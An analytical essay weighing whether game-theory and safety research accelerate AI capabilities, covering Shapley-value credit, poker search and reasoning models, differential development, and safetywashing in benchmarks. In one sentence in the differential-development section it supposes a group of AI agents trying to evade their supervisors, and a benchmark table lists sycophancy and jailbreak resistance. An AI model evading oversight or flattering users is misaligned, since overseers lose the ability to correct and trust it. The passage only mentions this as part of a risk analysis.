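Training after pretraining can produce large gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for three Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress nearly doubled in speed from April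 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, though the timing does not prove that this shift caused the speedup.

These results make it harder to dismiss reinforcement learning as a minor final step in training. But they do not confirm Habryka's estimate for RLHF, because reinforcement learning can also reward a model for correct mathematics or working code, with no human rating each answer. Nor do they settle whether earlier research brought reasoning models sooner. They may even support Christiano on replaceability, because if reinforcement learning is so useful, it is hard to believe every capable laboratory would have ignored it for long.

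### Why individual contributions can add up to more than the whole

Christiano also objected that the $10 billion figure gave ChatGPT too much credit. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to spend and the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano argued that if each of these were credited as generously as ChatGPT, together they would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

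This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as a later comment pointed out, the sizes of independent effects can add up to more than the typical total swing. If a hundred unrelated causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, many of them cancel out, and the typical combined swing is about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion. A typical swing of $100 billion is therefore consistent with a hundred causes of that size, while simple addition would allow only ten.

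Counterfactual impacts can also add up to more than the total when people depend on one another. Suppose that three contributors produce a result worth 12 units, and that all of that value would be lost if any one of them were missing. Each contributor then has a counterfactual impact of 12, so the three impacts add up to 36, although the world gained only 12.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides the 12 units without double counting. It supposes that the contributors join one at a time and credits each with what they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. Here the first two to join add nothing, and the third adds 12. Each of the three contributors comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 2 × 12 ÷ 6 = 4.

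The shares become unequal when some contributors are easier to replace. Suppose that a company has built a base model and needs one idea to turn it into a product worth 12. Ana and Ben each have the idea, and either will do. Without the company there is no product, so its counterfactual impact is 12. Without Ana the company would use Ben's idea, and without Ben it would use Ana's, so each of them has a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley calculation goes like this:

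| Order of joining | Who adds the 12 units |
|---|---|
| Company, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Company, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, company, Ben | Company |
| Ben, company, Ana | Company |
| Ana, Ben, company | Company |
| Ben, Ana, company | Company |

The company completes the product in four of the six orders and gets 8. Ana and Ben each complete it in one order and each get 2.

### Which measure to use

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should usually prefer the Shapley value to counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and nobody gets credit for it. The same happens with harm in another of Sempere's examples, where ten people each release a copy of a dangerous language model. Any one of them can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway. Under the Shapley value,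 each is responsible for a tenth of it.

Sempere also shows how counterfactual reasoning can lead a group to a worse outcome. Alice and Bob each have $1,000. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. The joint project needs both contributions, so each person has a counterfactual impact of 15. Both therefore prefer it, and together they produce 15 units. Their Shapley values in the joint project are only 7.5 each, so if they maximised Shapley value instead, they would fund the separate projects and produce 20.

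Critics of the essay changed the example slightly. Suppose Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and cannot get the money back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else. If she still values the joint project at her Shapley value of 7.5, she will choose the worse option.

Defenders replied that this misuses the method. They said Bob's decision is now fixed, so Alice is the only person left in the calculation and should credit herself with all 15 units. That is correct, but with only one person deciding, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. Defenders also said that other funders' choices are often less fixed than they look, because funders watch and react to one another. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues more broadly that careless counterfactual reasoning leads people to miscount their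 own contribution.

A student or funder can use the counterfactual impact to estimate what will change if they do the work, given what everyone else is likely to do. The Shapley value is useful for sharing out credit or blame in hindsight, and for comparing several research lines that contributed to the same system. Cicero, for example, needed both a language model and a planning engine. If one assessor credited all of Cicero's effects to language models and another credited them all to game theory, they would count those effects twice.

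However, a Shapley value takes more guesswork. The assessor has to estimate what each possible group of contributors could have achieved, which means seven groups for three contributors and 1,023 for ten. The result also depends on who counts as one contributor. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's reminders help a government vaccinate more people, and the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the assessor counts the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. Anyone dividing credit among AI laboratories has to decide whether to count Google DeepMind as one contributor or as several teams.

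### When AI does much of the research

The evidence on duplication comes from research that people did at human speed. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If so, a published idea can matter more than it would if progress came mainly from larger computers, and a safety paper that contains a useful training trick could have a larger C.

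An idea's effect can also grow after publication. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers in which a new network design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient but much larger ones four times as efficient. An assessor who measured C in the year of publication, while training runs were still small, would have missed most of the effect.

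Rivals may be catching up faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and thought AI's work on research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

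In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI R&D have been poor. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

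The effect on the delay model has to be inferred. If all research goes twice as fast, a rival who would have needed 12 months needs six. In the example where a was 0.3, S falls to 6 and C to 0.25. The break-even k is still 7.2, but for someone who puts k at 5, the net contribution drops from 1.1 to 0.55. That person's k may also change, because each month would bring twice as much progress and people would have less time to prepare for it.

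The speed-up may also be uneven. AI probably helps most where a computer can score the answer, and capability research has many such tasks. Other people would then reproduce capability results sooner, while safety results that depend on careful human judgement would remain hard to replace. C would shrink more than S, so safety research with capability side effects would look better than it does now. If AI became equally good at safety research, that advantage would disappear. An assessor listing rivals should therefore consider what the next generation of models might do, as well as which human teams have enough computing power to use them.

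Making ideas easier to come up with would also change who gets the credit. In the example with Ana, Ben and the company, the company's Shapley value was 8 out of 12 because two people had the idea it needed. If 11 people or AI systems had it, the company would get 11 and each of them about 0.09. Algorithms could then account for most of the progress while the people who thought of them got hardly any credit.

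## Testing the claim that poker research brought reasoning models sooner

The strongest claim that game theory has advanced AI capabilities is that poker research brought reasoning models sooner. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, and rival laboratories soon released their own reasoning models. Noam Brown, one of o1's developers, had previously built poker programs that showed how much an AI system can gain from test-time compute, the computing it uses when it answers rather than when it learns. The Decoder's *OpenAI's reasoning expert sees "lots of vague AI hype" on social media* (2025) called o1 "a direct result of this work".

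To estimate the counterfactual, an assessor first has to define the result, which here is a general language model that has learned to reason at length and gives better answers the longer it reasons. "AI that thinks before it acts" is too broad a definition, because chess programs have done that for decades. The assessor then has to estimate how much later such a language model would have arrived without the poker research.

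### How Libratus and Pluribus searched

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the game Libratus played, has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to solve one by one. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that researchers got round this by solving a smaller version of the game in advance. The smaller version treats similar hands as identical and allows only a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm call its solution a blueprint.

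For years, research groups competed mainly by computing bigger blueprints. Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, the slides for a 2026 lecture at Stanford, says the annual computer poker competition "turned into a competition of scaling models". In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon, played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes.)

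Libratus also started from a blueprint, but during a hand it worked out a new, more detailed strategy for the situation it had reached. This is harder in poker than in chess or Go, where a program can look ahead from the current position and ignore everything else. In poker, the best strategy for the rest of the hand depends on what the opponent could have gained by playing differently earlier.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a coin that only the first player can see. She can sell it, which earns her $0.50 on average if it landed heads and costs her $0.50 if it landed tails. Or she can make the second player guess how it landed, losing $1 if he is right and winning $1 if he is wrong. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of the time, because she then does no better by making him guess than by selling. If the two sale values are swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters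 of the time. His best strategy therefore depends on what she could have earned by selling, even though the guessing game itself is the same.

A program that plans only the rest of the hand can therefore be exploited. One remedy is to give the opponent an imaginary option in the new calculation to refuse to play on and take what they could have won against the blueprint. If the new strategy never makes playing on more attractive than refusing, it is at least as safe as the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm got better results by estimating what the opponent would win if both sides played well, but this gave up that guarantee of safety.

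The same method dealt with unexpected bets. Earlier programs treated a $101 bet like the $100 bet they had prepared for, while the new method calculated a response to $101.

Pluribus faced five opponents, and early in a hand it could not search to the end. It searched a few moves ahead and then modelled each remaining player as finishing the hand with one of four strategies: the blueprint, or a version of it that folded, called or raised more often.

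### Search compared with a bigger blueprint

Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit of search in simplified versions of poker. They calculated exploitability, which is how much worse a strategy does than an equilibrium strategy when it meets a perfect opponent. Their coarse blueprint sorted the possible card situations at one stage of the game into 200 groups. The detailed one used 30,000 groups in the two "flop" games and 20,000 in the "turn" game. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and lower is better:

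| Game | Coarse blueprint | Coarse blueprint with search | Detailed blueprint, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop game | 88.69 | 9.56 | 9.13 |
| Large flop game | 283.7 | 49.13 | 41.41 |
| Turn game | 684.6 | 113.3 | 345.5 |

In the flop games, adding search to the coarse blueprint was nearly as good as making the blueprint 150 times as detailed. In the turn game, the coarse blueprint with search was only about a third as exploitable as a blueprint with 100 times as many groups.

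Search could also make a strategy easier to exploit. The simplest kind assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. When Brown and Sandholm added it to the detailed blueprint in the large flop game, exploitability rose from 41 to 397.

Better search also reduced the need for large computers. Microsoft's *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, the abstract of a talk Brown gave as a student, describes Modicum, a master-level poker program that needed only a four-core processor and 16 GB of memory to build.

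Brown later told Latent Space that in poker, Diplomacy and the cooperative card game Hanabi, thinking before acting improved play as much as making a model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. The 2017 results show that search helped a great deal, but they can't confirm a figure that high, because the most detailed blueprint had only 150 times as many groups as the coarsest.

### From Carnegie Mellon to OpenAI

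Brown built Libratus as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, with Tuomas Sandholm as his adviser. He finished his doctorate in 2020, according to SuperDataScience's *A.I. For Crushing Humans at Poker and Board Games*. He worked at Meta on game-playing programs, including Cicero, before joining OpenAI in 2023.

While still at Meta, Brown said on the AI company Imbue's podcast that developers were scaling up the training of language models while the cost of running them stayed fixed. This is better evidence than his later recollections because it shows he was thinking about the problem before o1 existed.

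Noam Brown's colleague Hunter Lightman had spent most of his time at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, from soon after o1's release, Lightman recalls that their early meetings were all about test-time compute. He says Brown repeatedly asked why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that it improved when they did.

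The poker algorithms themselves probably contributed little. Brown told Sequoia that the search method used for Go does not work in poker, and that methods for thinking longer were still specific to each game. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in ordinary text, and the model learned to detect its mistakes and try another approach.

Learning also works differently in the two settings. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, search in the Go program AlphaGo finds a better move at every turn, which gives the network a specific target to learn from. Simple reinforcement learning on a language model has to work out which of more than 100,000 fragments of text led to the right answer. So if poker brought o1 sooner, it was mainly by convincing Brown that thinking time was worth the extra computation.

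### Evidence that the poker work mattered

Brown recalls that many colleagues at OpenAI wanted reinforcement learning for a different reason. They expected to run short of training data before they ran short of computing power, and hoped to learn more from the data they had. If few of them were thinking about test-time compute, Brown's experience with games may have supplied an important idea.

However, a team trying only to save data could have made the same discovery by accident. Brown's slides include R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released after o1. Its answers grew longer and more accurate during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek already knew about o1, but the result suggests that a model can learn to reason for longer without anyone designing it to.

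OpenAI also had to decide how much computing power to spend on the idea. Brown told Latent Space that the early results convinced him in about October or November 2023. Others questioned whether the method would work on many kinds of problem, and computing power spent on reasoning couldn't be used for other work. Someone who had seen search transform poker could have influenced that decision.

Brown also describes a colleague who left for a rival laboratory before OpenAI announced o1, and who thought OpenAI was making too much of its reasoning models. After the announcement, the rival's researchers saw o1 as a big deal and changed their whole agenda to work on reasoning. If the story is accurate, at least one competitor was not close behind, and reasoning models might have arrived much later without OpenAI. But this is evidence of OpenAI's importance, and OpenAI might have succeeded without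 Brown or poker research.

### Evidence that others would have got there anyway

Over a meal in late 2021, Brown told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that artificial general intelligence was a long way off because language models had no general way to reason and finding one would be hard. Sutskever agreed that the models needed one but said "maybe it's not that hard". Brown now says his estimate was wrong.

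Brown's account suggests that OpenAI was working towards reasoning models before he arrived. He later learned that Sutskever and others there had already been working on reinforcement learning, with some success. When he joined, he read internal documents from 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. He also told Sequoia that OpenAI's leaders kept funding the research after early setbacks, and that other people were trying their own approaches while he tried his. Latent Space reports a rumour, which it describes as unconfirmed, that OpenAI had a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to explore test-time compute.

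Anyone could have learned the value of search from Go. Brown told Sequoia that AlphaGo spent about 30 seconds on each move and that without that time it was noticeably worse than the best human players. Poker research showed that search could also work when players hide information from one another, but that matters little when a model is solving a mathematics problem.

By 2022 researchers had also shown that language models could give better answers by using more computing on each question, for example when prompted to write out their steps. Google's mathematics model Minerva went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a standard test when researchers generated many solutions and took the most common answer. The gains levelled off before 100 solutions, as Brown notes in his slides, so this method could not match o1, but the improvement gave every laboratory a reason to look for a better one.

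The training behind reasoning models also required models that were already good enough to benefit from it. Brown thinks reasoning models could have come somewhat earlier, but that the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Poker research therefore could not have brought reasoning models forward by many years. Once several companies had strong enough models, any of them might have found the method.

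Poker researchers also competed with one another. Brown and Sandholm improved on other researchers' search methods, and they mention that DeepStack, another poker program, used a technique similar to one of theirs soon afterwards.

The published record covers the poker results, the work on Go and the language-model research of 2022. Everything about what happened inside OpenAI comes from interviews, mostly with Brown. He has an obvious stake in the story, although he gives Sutskever a lot of credit and admits to misjudging how hard the problem was. The evidence about the rival laboratory is weaker still, because Brown was repeating what one unnamed person told him.

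### Estimating the delay

Two illustrative cases give a range for how much later reasoning models would have arrived without the poker research. In the high case, there is a 20% chance of a six-month delay and otherwise no delay, so the expected delay is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months. In the low case, there is a 5% chance of a two-month delay, so the expected delay is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 months, or about three days.

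Changing one number at a time shows which matters more:

| Case | Chance of a delay | Length of delay | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High case | 20% | 6 months | 1.2 months |
| High case with a shorter delay | 20% | 2 months | 0.4 months |
| High case with a lower chance | 5% | 6 months | 0.3 months |
| Low case | 5% | 2 months | 0.1 month |

The chance of any delay matters slightly more than its length, and it is also harder to judge from outside. It would help most to know what OpenAI was planning before Brown joined. If researchers there were already training language models to reason for longer, the chance would be close to zero and the length of the delay would hardly matter. If nobody intended to spend much on thinking time until Brown argued for it, a 50% chance would be reasonable, and a six-month delay would then give an expected delay of three months.

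The available evidence better fits a low estimate of how much sooner poker research brought reasoning models. OpenAI's leaders already wanted a way for models to reason, the company was working on reinforcement learning, and published research on Go and language models pointed in the same direction. The main reason for a higher estimate is Lightman's account of how hard Brown pushed for test-time compute, since it comes from someone other than Brown who was there.

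These figures are for reasoning models, but C in the delay formula covers AI capabilities as a whole. Epoch AI found that the speed of progress nearly doubled from April 2024. If reasoning models caused all of that increase, each month without them would have produced about half as much progress, and developers would have needed about half a month at the faster speed to catch up. C would then be between 0.05 and 0.6 months, or roughly two to 18 days.

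Companies deserve only part of the credit or blame for that. Brown and Sandholm built Libratus and published their results on search at a university, so the comparison of search with bigger blueprints would exist even if no AI company had hired a game theorist. Meta contributed by paying for several more years of similar work.

### Why self-play is harder to transfer

Game-playing programs became so strong through self-play as well as search. AlphaGo first learned from human games, then used search, and also played against itself until it was far better than any person. Language models have followed the first two steps, by learning from human writing and then learning to reason. According to *Multi-Agent AI* (2025), notes on a lecture Brown gave at Berkeley that October, they still lacked self-play. If self-play worked as well for them as it did for Go, game theory would contribute much more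 to AI capabilities.

Brown thinks people expect too much from self-play because they have seen it work in Go and chess, where a player usually wants only to avoid losing. Most useful tasks have no opponent to beat, so someone has to decide what the model should try to achieve.

He gave Latent Space an example from mathematics. Suppose one model sets problems, another tries to solve them, and the first wins whenever the second fails. This is a zero-sum game, but the first model can win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers. The second would practice tedious arithmetic and learn little that a mathematician would value. A better reward would have to measure whether a problem is interesting, and game theory doesn't provide a way to do that.

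Brown had already run into a similar difficulty with Diplomacy. He began by looking for an equilibrium strategy, as he had in poker, but this worked badly in a game where players have to cooperate. The program needed to learn how people played and adapt to them. So even within games, the method behind Libratus was of limited use once players could help one another.

### OpenAI's reasons for multi-agent research

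OpenAI makes a separate case for its newer multi-agent team, which Brown presented from the start as a route to better reasoning. In 2025 he explained the idea to Latent Space by comparing AI systems to cavemen. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, he argued, but billions of them have cooperated and competed for thousands of years and built a civilisation. He suggested that AI agents doing the same might go far beyond their current abilities.

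He also said that much of the earlier multi-agent field had been misguided because it relied on hand-designed rules that did not improve with more computing. He said OpenAI was taking a very different approach. This is a reason not to credit older game theory with whatever the new team achieves.

By 2026 Brown was giving a more practical reason. A single chain of reasoning proceeds one step at a time, so a model that thinks for long enough keeps its user waiting for days or years. Brown told Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that having several agents work at once uses computing less efficiently, because no agent has all the information, but gets an answer sooner. OpenAI's 10,000 agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow, and generated 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Patel estimated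 that one person would need about 4,000 years of full-time work to think that much.

It is unclear how much the number of agents mattered. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI never tested whether 1,000 agents would have done nearly as well, because such large runs are expensive. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model improved most between one agent and 10. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

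Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams have given mixed results. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes an experiment with four older models and five kinds of team. A single agent with as much computing power as a team almost always did at least as well on problems that took several steps of reasoning. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the text, apparently because dividing the work helped the agents pick out what was relevant.

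OpenAI got a more favourable result on a task that was easy to divide. It had thousands of agents each study how disrupting a particular gene affected mouse brain cells, and compared their reports with a single agent's. In a blind comparison, experts preferred the many agents' reports 75% of the time, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The many agents cited more than 700 references, while the single agent cited 11 on the largest workload. Thousands of agents probably used far more computing, so the result does not show that teamwork made the reports better.

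If multi-agent research mostly helps AI systems produce answers faster, it will add most to capabilities where speed itself leads to better models, and the obvious example is AI research. Understanding AI reports that Brown does not expect agent teams to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but he has not ruled out three times.

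## Comparing the gain in safety with the gain in capabilities

The estimate of how much sooner reasoning models arrived because of poker research covers only the research's effect on capabilities. To judge a whole line of research, an assessor also has to measure its effect on safety and compare the two. Research can improve both and still leave people worse off if it spreads dangerous abilities faster than it spreads ways to control them.

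### Getting protection first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this concern "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how quickly technologies arrive and in what order. Differential technological development means using that influence to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, it would mean developing vaccines and sensors sooner and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

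Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into advice for governments and funders in *Differential technology development*. They proposed applying the approach of climate policy to other risks. Climate policy has already sped up the development of low-emission technologies to reduce the harm from older ones. Their forum post *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* defines four kinds of technology. The examples below come from *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by their co-author Anders Sandberg.

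| Kind of technology | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Making dangerous pathogens spread more easily |
| Safety | Changes a risky technology to make it less harmful | Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Reduces the risk without changing the risky technology | Encryption that quantum computers cannot break |
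| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

By these definitions, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a safety technology, because it changes the model. A separate program that watches for attacks by AI agents is a defensive technology.

Sandberg thinks the approach works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose many effects are hard to predict. Even experts can misjudge a specialised result. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no value in it, and American engineers used it to develop the stealth bomber. Game theory is harder to judge than radar, because the same result about bargaining might help a treaty negotiator, a company's pricing software or a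 group of AI agents trying to evade their supervisors.

William MacAskill applied the idea to different abilities within AI in January 2026, in Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*. He is most worried about AI that can do AI research, because it could speed up progress so much that people would have little time to respond. He suggests that only an international project should be allowed to use more than a set amount of computing to train AI that can do AI research or produce things like engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other advanced AI. Governments would pay for AI that helps people make good decisions, including systems for forecasting, policy analysis and finding agreements that benefit both sides.

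MacAskill admits that someone might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things, and a reader asked how anyone would draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. Research on how agents negotiate and divide up work could fall on either side of that line, since it could help countries reach treaties or help thousands of agents do AI research together.

### Disagreements about what counts as protective

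Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that thoughtful people often disagree about which technologies are protective. Even a shield against nuclear missiles may not be. Many analysts thought the one Ronald Reagan proposed would make nuclear war more likely, because a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. People also disagree about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. Some see it as protection against global warming, while Bostrom has warned against developing forms of it that would let individuals change the climate on their own.

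Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, because it could advise on policy and help people build defences against dangerous nanotechnology sooner. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people would now call work on it protective. In 2002 more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology than about AI, and he wonders whether what people call protective just depends on what they fear at the time. Still, he finds it at least plausible that people will need superintelligence to protect themselves from other technologies.

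Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, tried to quantify Bostrom's argument. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, the median participant had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over 85 years and assumed that safe advanced AI would eliminate that risk. Getting advanced AI a year sooner would then remove 14 ÷ 85 = 0.165 points of risk. If 20 more years of preparation would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, losing one of those years would add 0.125 points, so on these numbers faster AI makes extinction slightly less likely.

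Different risk estimates can reverse the answer. In the survey, AI accounted for about a third as much risk as everything else combined. On that estimate, a year's speed-up was worthwhile unless it increased the risk from AI by more than 3.3% of its original size. If AI were three times as risky as everything else combined, an increase of 0.4% would cancel the benefit. Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and noted that the other dangers might not arrive until after advanced AI did, in which case the speed-up would not avoid them.

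In the delay formula, k is the harm from each month of faster capabilities. Beckstead's model shows that k could be negative for someone who fears other dangers enough, so an assessor should say which danger the research is supposed to reduce before scoring it. Nielsen also recommends getting several independent judgements and repeating them regularly.

### A test for a single technique

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a narrower test, which looks at one technique and one measurable safety goal at a time:

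1. Measure how much the technique improves the safety goal.
2. Measure whether people could use it to improve general capabilities, for example by checking a model's accuracy at recognising images or its scores in video games.
3. Compare the safety gain with the gain that better capabilities would have brought by default.

They illustrate this with anomaly detection, noticing when an AI system meets something unlike its training data, such as a new kind of attack. They compared how accurately image-recognition models labelled ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with how well they spotted anomalies. More accurate models were usually better at spotting anomalies too, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a better image classifier. But some methods improved anomaly detection without making a model much more accurate, and only that kind of improvement made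 the model safer than gains in accuracy would have made it anyway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy usually comes with half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds 2 points of accuracy and 8 of detection has improved detection by 7 points more than expected. Another method with the same safety gain of 8 points adds 16 points of accuracy, so its detection has improved only as much as expected.

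The test can miss side effects that do not show up in the model's scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask researchers to name a way their own work could speed up capabilities. They answered this themselves for a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the researchers had altered a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. Measuring the agents' behavior would not have revealed this change, but Hendrycks and Mazeika judged its effect small because other tools already offered similar speed-ups.

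A technique can also do very well on the test and have almost no effect on the world. Adversarial training teaches a model to recognise images that someone has altered to fool it, but it also makes the model less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as a clear improvement in the balance between safety and capabilities, but say that most real image classifiers do not use it. The share of developers who adopt the result, a in the delay formula, would be close to zero.

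### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, mostly reward models for being more capable.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, and these scores accounted for about 71% of the variation across the tests. The average model scored about zero. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, while the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored -7.56.

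Next they ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, zero means they were unrelated, and -100% means one was the reverse of the other. A higher safety score always means a safer model. For comparison, the general-ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

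| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts; used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats different groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get round its safeguards | -31.4% |
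| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | -49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | -66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured general capabilities or the computing used in training. They used the term "safetywashing" for presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, and recommended that creators of safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with capability. They also found it hard to guess this correlation from a benchmark's subject. For example, more capable models were better at recognising moral norms but did worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how they behave.

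The correlation between calibration and accuracy depends heavily on the measure of calibration used. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. The Brier score, also a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% because it adds a second term that shrinks as a very accurate model makes fewer mistakes.

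For example, suppose one model is always 50% confident and is right half the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so its Brier score is 0.25. Another model is always 80% confident and is right 90% of the time, so its score is 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Lower is better, so the badly calibrated model has the better score.

#### What the correlations can and cannot establish

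A correlation across models does not show what a technique does to one model. The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which could explain part of the correlation. Ren and colleagues accept that researchers can isolate a technique's effect by holding the model constant, but they doubt that people will keep doing this once a benchmark becomes popular.

Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, is a good example from the game-theory research. A new model's higher score on QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, would by itself be very little evidence of a gain in safety. We would have much better evidence that debate helps people supervise AI if the same judge reached the right answer more often after hearing the same two models debate.

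A high correlation between scores on a safety benchmark and general capability can also be good news. If the benchmark measures something people want, the problem may go away as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models will not fix. They also call theoretical work on alignment a counterproductive guide to safety research, but their evidence is too weak to support this, because a poor benchmark for a problem does not show that the problem is unimportant.

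The correlations also come from older models. By early 2026, according to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models were better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed their developers' written rules for behaviour. An assessor should recalculate the correlations with current models before relying on them, especially the negative ones, because developers may since have trained models to avoid those faults.

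### Whether to use the ratio or the gap

Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the goal as improving the safety-capabilities ratio. Someone else might want to close the gap between capabilities and safety instead, and the ratio and the gap can give opposite answers. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Safety | Capability | Safety ÷ capability | Capability − safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 6 |
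| After | 6 | 13 | 0.46 | 7 |

Suppose the capability score counts the dangerous things an AI system can do, and the safety score counts how many of them people can reliably prevent. The share they cannot reliably prevent then falls from 60% to 54%. If every failure does about the same damage, the ratio is the right measure, because it shows how often prevention fails.

If the damage from each failure grows in proportion to capability, the gap is the right measure. Expected harm is then the share of failures multiplied by capability, which is 6/10 × 10 = 6 before and 7/13 × 13 = 7 after. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues similarly that alignment is improving, but not by enough to match the higher stakes that come with greater capability. The gap is probably the better guide for agents that people trust with more important work each year, while the ratio makes more sense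 for a chatbot that keeps answering the same kinds of question.

The ratio and the gap both depend on how the assessor builds the scales. Adding 100 to every score in the example would make the ratio fall from 104/110 = 0.945 to 106/113 = 0.938. Ratios are therefore meaningless for the capability scores that Ren and colleagues calculated, where zero is just the average model. Doubling the safety scores would make the gap shrink from 2 to 1. Comparing the safety gain with the default gain avoids both problems, because neither change can turn a better-than-default result into a worse-than-default one.

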